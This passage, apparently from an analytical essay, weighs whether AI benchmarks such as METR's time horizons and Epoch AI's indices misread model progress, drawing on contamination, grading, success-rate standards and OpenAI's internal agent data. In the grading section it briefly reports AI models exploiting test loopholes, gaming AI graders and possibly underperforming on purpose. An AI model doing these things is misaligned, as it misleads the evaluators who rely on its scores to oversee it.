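| Mythos Preview | Public ECI, using Fable 5 | About 1 month ahead of trend | 2 months | Jump concentrated in some skills; Anthropic had been behind |
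| Mythos Preview | Older hacking benchmarks | Similar to GPT-5.5 | Never showed the full gain | Ceilings; early version tested |
| Mythos Preview | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | About 7 months ahead of trend | 2 months | Harder benchmarks had to appear first |
| Progress at Anthropic | Anthropic's August report | AI had not yet doubled the pace | 10 months | Saturating tests; later models missing |
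| Progress at Anthropic | METR's analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times the earlier pace | 13 months | Several later models needed to establish a new pace |

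## When evaluations read too high

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed applies to well-specified tasks. A model can improve greatly on such tasks, and an evaluation can promptly record the improvement, without the model becoming much more useful in ordinary work. A score can therefore be much too high as a guide to what a model can do in real work, which is how most people use it. This is the strongest objection to the idea that evaluations generally underestimate fast progress.

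### Leaked answers and targeted training

Test questions and their solutions often end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. If a model has memorized a share *L* of the answers and would get a fraction *p* of the other questions right, then

score = *L* + (1 − *L*)*p*

If two models have each memorized a fifth of the answers, the older one, which would otherwise score 50%, scores 60%, and the newer one, which would otherwise score 70%, scores 76%. Both scores are too high, but the gain shrinks from 20 points to 16, so a constant rate of memorization hides some progress. If the newer model had memorized two fifths of the answers, it would score 82% and the gain would look like 22 points, so a rising rate can exaggerate progress.

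Witkin's *Against the METR graph* examines how much of METR's original suite was public. Most of the suite's tasks came from a collection called HCAST, and Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public but the solutions weren't. Models could have memorized this public material, but the counts don't show how much they did. Removing the public tasks from METR's newer suite barely changed most models' horizons, although a smaller share of that suite was public.

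Developers can also train models on the skills that tests measure without using the test questions. The scores are then accurate for the tested kind of task but don't reliably predict performance on other kinds, so the acceleration that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics may not extend to other work. In an editorial for an annual review of AI safety research, gleech described the AI of 2025 as "much more impressive but not proportionally more useful" than the previous year's.

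### Tidy tasks and automatic marking

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check. As Lee points out, tasks in real workplaces often depend on other tasks and other people, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR itself notes, in a list of differences that Witkin quotes, that its tasks rarely penalize a single mistake or require economical use of a limited resource.

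METR scored its original tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. A low success rate on messy tasks also doesn't show that models were improving more slowly on them.

Automatic grading can accept work that a person would reject. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. If that proportion held for every model, a rise from 40% to 80% on the benchmark would mean a rise from 20% to 40% in acceptable changes. The benchmark would overstate the success rate and its gain in percentage points, but the rate would still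 have doubled. Maintainers reject some human work too, so the gap between passing tests and being accepted isn't entirely due to AI.

Models can also pass a test by cheating. A model that solves half the tasks honestly and finds loopholes in a tenth of the rest scores 55%. If its successors find more loopholes, the growing error will look like progress. METR reviews suspicious runs for this reason. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing output that AI graders rate highly. He also worries that it sometimes underperforms on purpose, which would make its scores too low.

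### Is a 50% success rate enough?

A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its headline time horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's original horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was no better than those of older models. Applying METR's formula to the two figures gives a 95% horizon of under two minutes. METR's curves were probably too shallow at the time, which makes the stricter horizons too short, but the difference between the standards is large even so.

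Marcus objects to the 50% standard because he considers reliability the central weakness of generative AI. The best reply came from a reader, who commented on his essay that 50% success can transform people's work if they check the output before using it, but is a disaster if the output goes straight to customers.

The cost of checking decides which of these applies. Suppose a task takes a person *t* hours, checking an agent's attempt takes *c* hours, and the person redoes any task that the agent failed. The expected time is

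*c* + (1 − *p*)*t*

so the agent saves time whenever *c* is less than *pt*. For a 4-hour task with a 50% success rate, half an hour of checking brings the expected time down to 2.5 hours. Three hours of checking pushes it up to 5. This assumes that the check catches every failure. Lewis adds that for some goals, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative.

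Whether 50% or 95% is the right standard depends on the purpose. A 50% horizon is a reasonable measure of what a model can sometimes do, which matters for research and for some dangerous capabilities, but it overstates what people can safely delegate without checking.

Unchecked errors matter more when a job has many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five in a row right 86% of the time and twenty in a row only 54% of the time.

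### How often do agents succeed at OpenAI?

Companies can avoid some of these problems by counting how often agents succeed at work that staff actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

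The rates varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
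| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

With differences this large, the average depends heavily on which tasks people delegate. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring fell to a quarter of the tasks, the average would drop to 39% even if the agents stayed the same.

OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The rise from 23% to 46% would exaggerate the improvement if researchers learned what agents are good at and chose easier tasks, and understate it if they came to trust agents with harder work. In its September report, OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work, which favours the second possibility. Comparing tasks within the two-to-four-hour range corrects for length, but not for how vague or unfamiliar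 a task is.

The measurements also have weaknesses. In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. It also reported that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting all successes would have made the agents look much more independent than they were.

Staff found the agents useful despite their low success rates. When staff were asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. People can get a lot of help from an agent that often needs correcting, and a measure of unaided success doesn't count that help.

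### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons are badly misleading about real work. It converts ECI scores into 80% time horizons, using the rule that about five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, and compares them with horizons derived from the two companies' internal success rates.

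| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal 80% horizon | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Benchmark horizon as a multiple of the internal one | 33 | 41 |
| Implied benchmark horizon | About 9 hours | About 6 hours |
| Multiple left after a tenfold correction for human times | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The last row allows for the largest known mismatch. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code, then an hour on OpenAI's scale could equal up to ten hours on METR's. At METR's 3.6-month doubling time, the gap for OpenAI equals 18 months of progress before correcting for this mismatch and six months after.

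Tenfold is the top of the range, so the true correction could be smaller. Nobody timed people on OpenAI's internal tasks, and METR's times have problems too. Witkin objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work, though METR also paid bonuses for speed. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let people use language models on some tasks, which would have shortened their times. According to the same post, such differences probably affect the level of a time horizon more than its doubling time.

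The tasks also differ. Some internal assignments are ambiguous or impossible, and some fail because a tool breaks. Suppose 15% of assignments fail for such reasons, regardless of length. The agent then has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If METR's formula with a slope of 1 applies to the remaining assignments, the 80% horizon falls by 75%, while the 50% horizon falls by only 30%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for these failures, but a small error in that allowance would change the result substantially.

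Changing only the success standard shrinks the gap. The rough horizons below come from a curve through OpenAI's two October success rates, with each rate placed at the middle of its range of task lengths.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

If the benchmark curve has a slope of 1, a 9-hour horizon at 80% success corresponds to about 35 hours at 50%. That is 16 times OpenAI's internal figure instead of 33, and a tenfold correction for human times then removes most of the remaining gap.

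Staff may also use cheaper models than the one behind the benchmark estimate, and they have less time than an evaluator to find the best set-up for each task. Internal success rates measure how agents perform in daily use, which can be well below what they can do with the best set-up reasonably available.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At that rate, it would rise 9.6 points in the seven months from March to October, enough to multiply time horizons by 3.8. The internal 50% horizon grew by a factor of only 2.6, and the 80% horizon hardly grew. But the 80% figures are extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of a few minutes, and staff were probably delegating harder work by October.

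The comparison is good evidence that people shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of a real assignment they can hand over to a model. It is much weaker evidence that benchmarks overstate capability by a factor of 33, or that real-world progress has nearly stopped.

### Tasks that need judgement

Tests of skills that ordinary benchmarks leave out provide better evidence of limited transfer. METR's November 2026 update included two such tests relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that models failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same update found rapid growth on tasks with checkable answers.

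*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers held strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the model's margin of error is about 10 points, so it was clearly worse than other researchers but barely distinguishable from chance.

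"Judgement" covers several skills, though, and models aren't equally good at all of them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly didn't come up with better questions. Hall and Myers also mention a contrary analysis, which holds that AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

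These tests show that high scores in programming don't guarantee good judgement, but they are poor measures of whether judgement is improving. A result of no useful evaluations is the lowest possible score, so models' proposals could have gone from hopeless to nearly useful without changing it. Human preferences are also a noisy standard for grading models, since experienced researchers disagree with one another on almost a quarter of even the carefully selected pairs.

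### Too high a level, too small a gain

An evaluation can overstate a model's useful capability and still understate how much that capability has recently improved. Suppose real tasks are three units harder than the tidy tasks on a benchmark, and success rates on both follow the simple item response curve.

| Capability | Benchmark score | Success in real work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 26.9% |
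| 3 | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 73.1% |

At every capability level, the benchmark score is far above the success rate in real work. But from level 3 to level 4, the benchmark score rises by 3 points while success in real work rises by 23. Someone who took the score as the real success rate would trust the model too much and miss most of its improvement.

In May 2026, METR's chart showed a 16-hour reading for Claude Mythos Preview, which could have misled readers in two ways. The reading was far longer than the assignments people could reliably leave to an agent. Five months later, OpenAI's agents still failed on more than half of tasks that take two to four hours. The reading may also have missed much of the model's improvement, because METR had too few long tasks.
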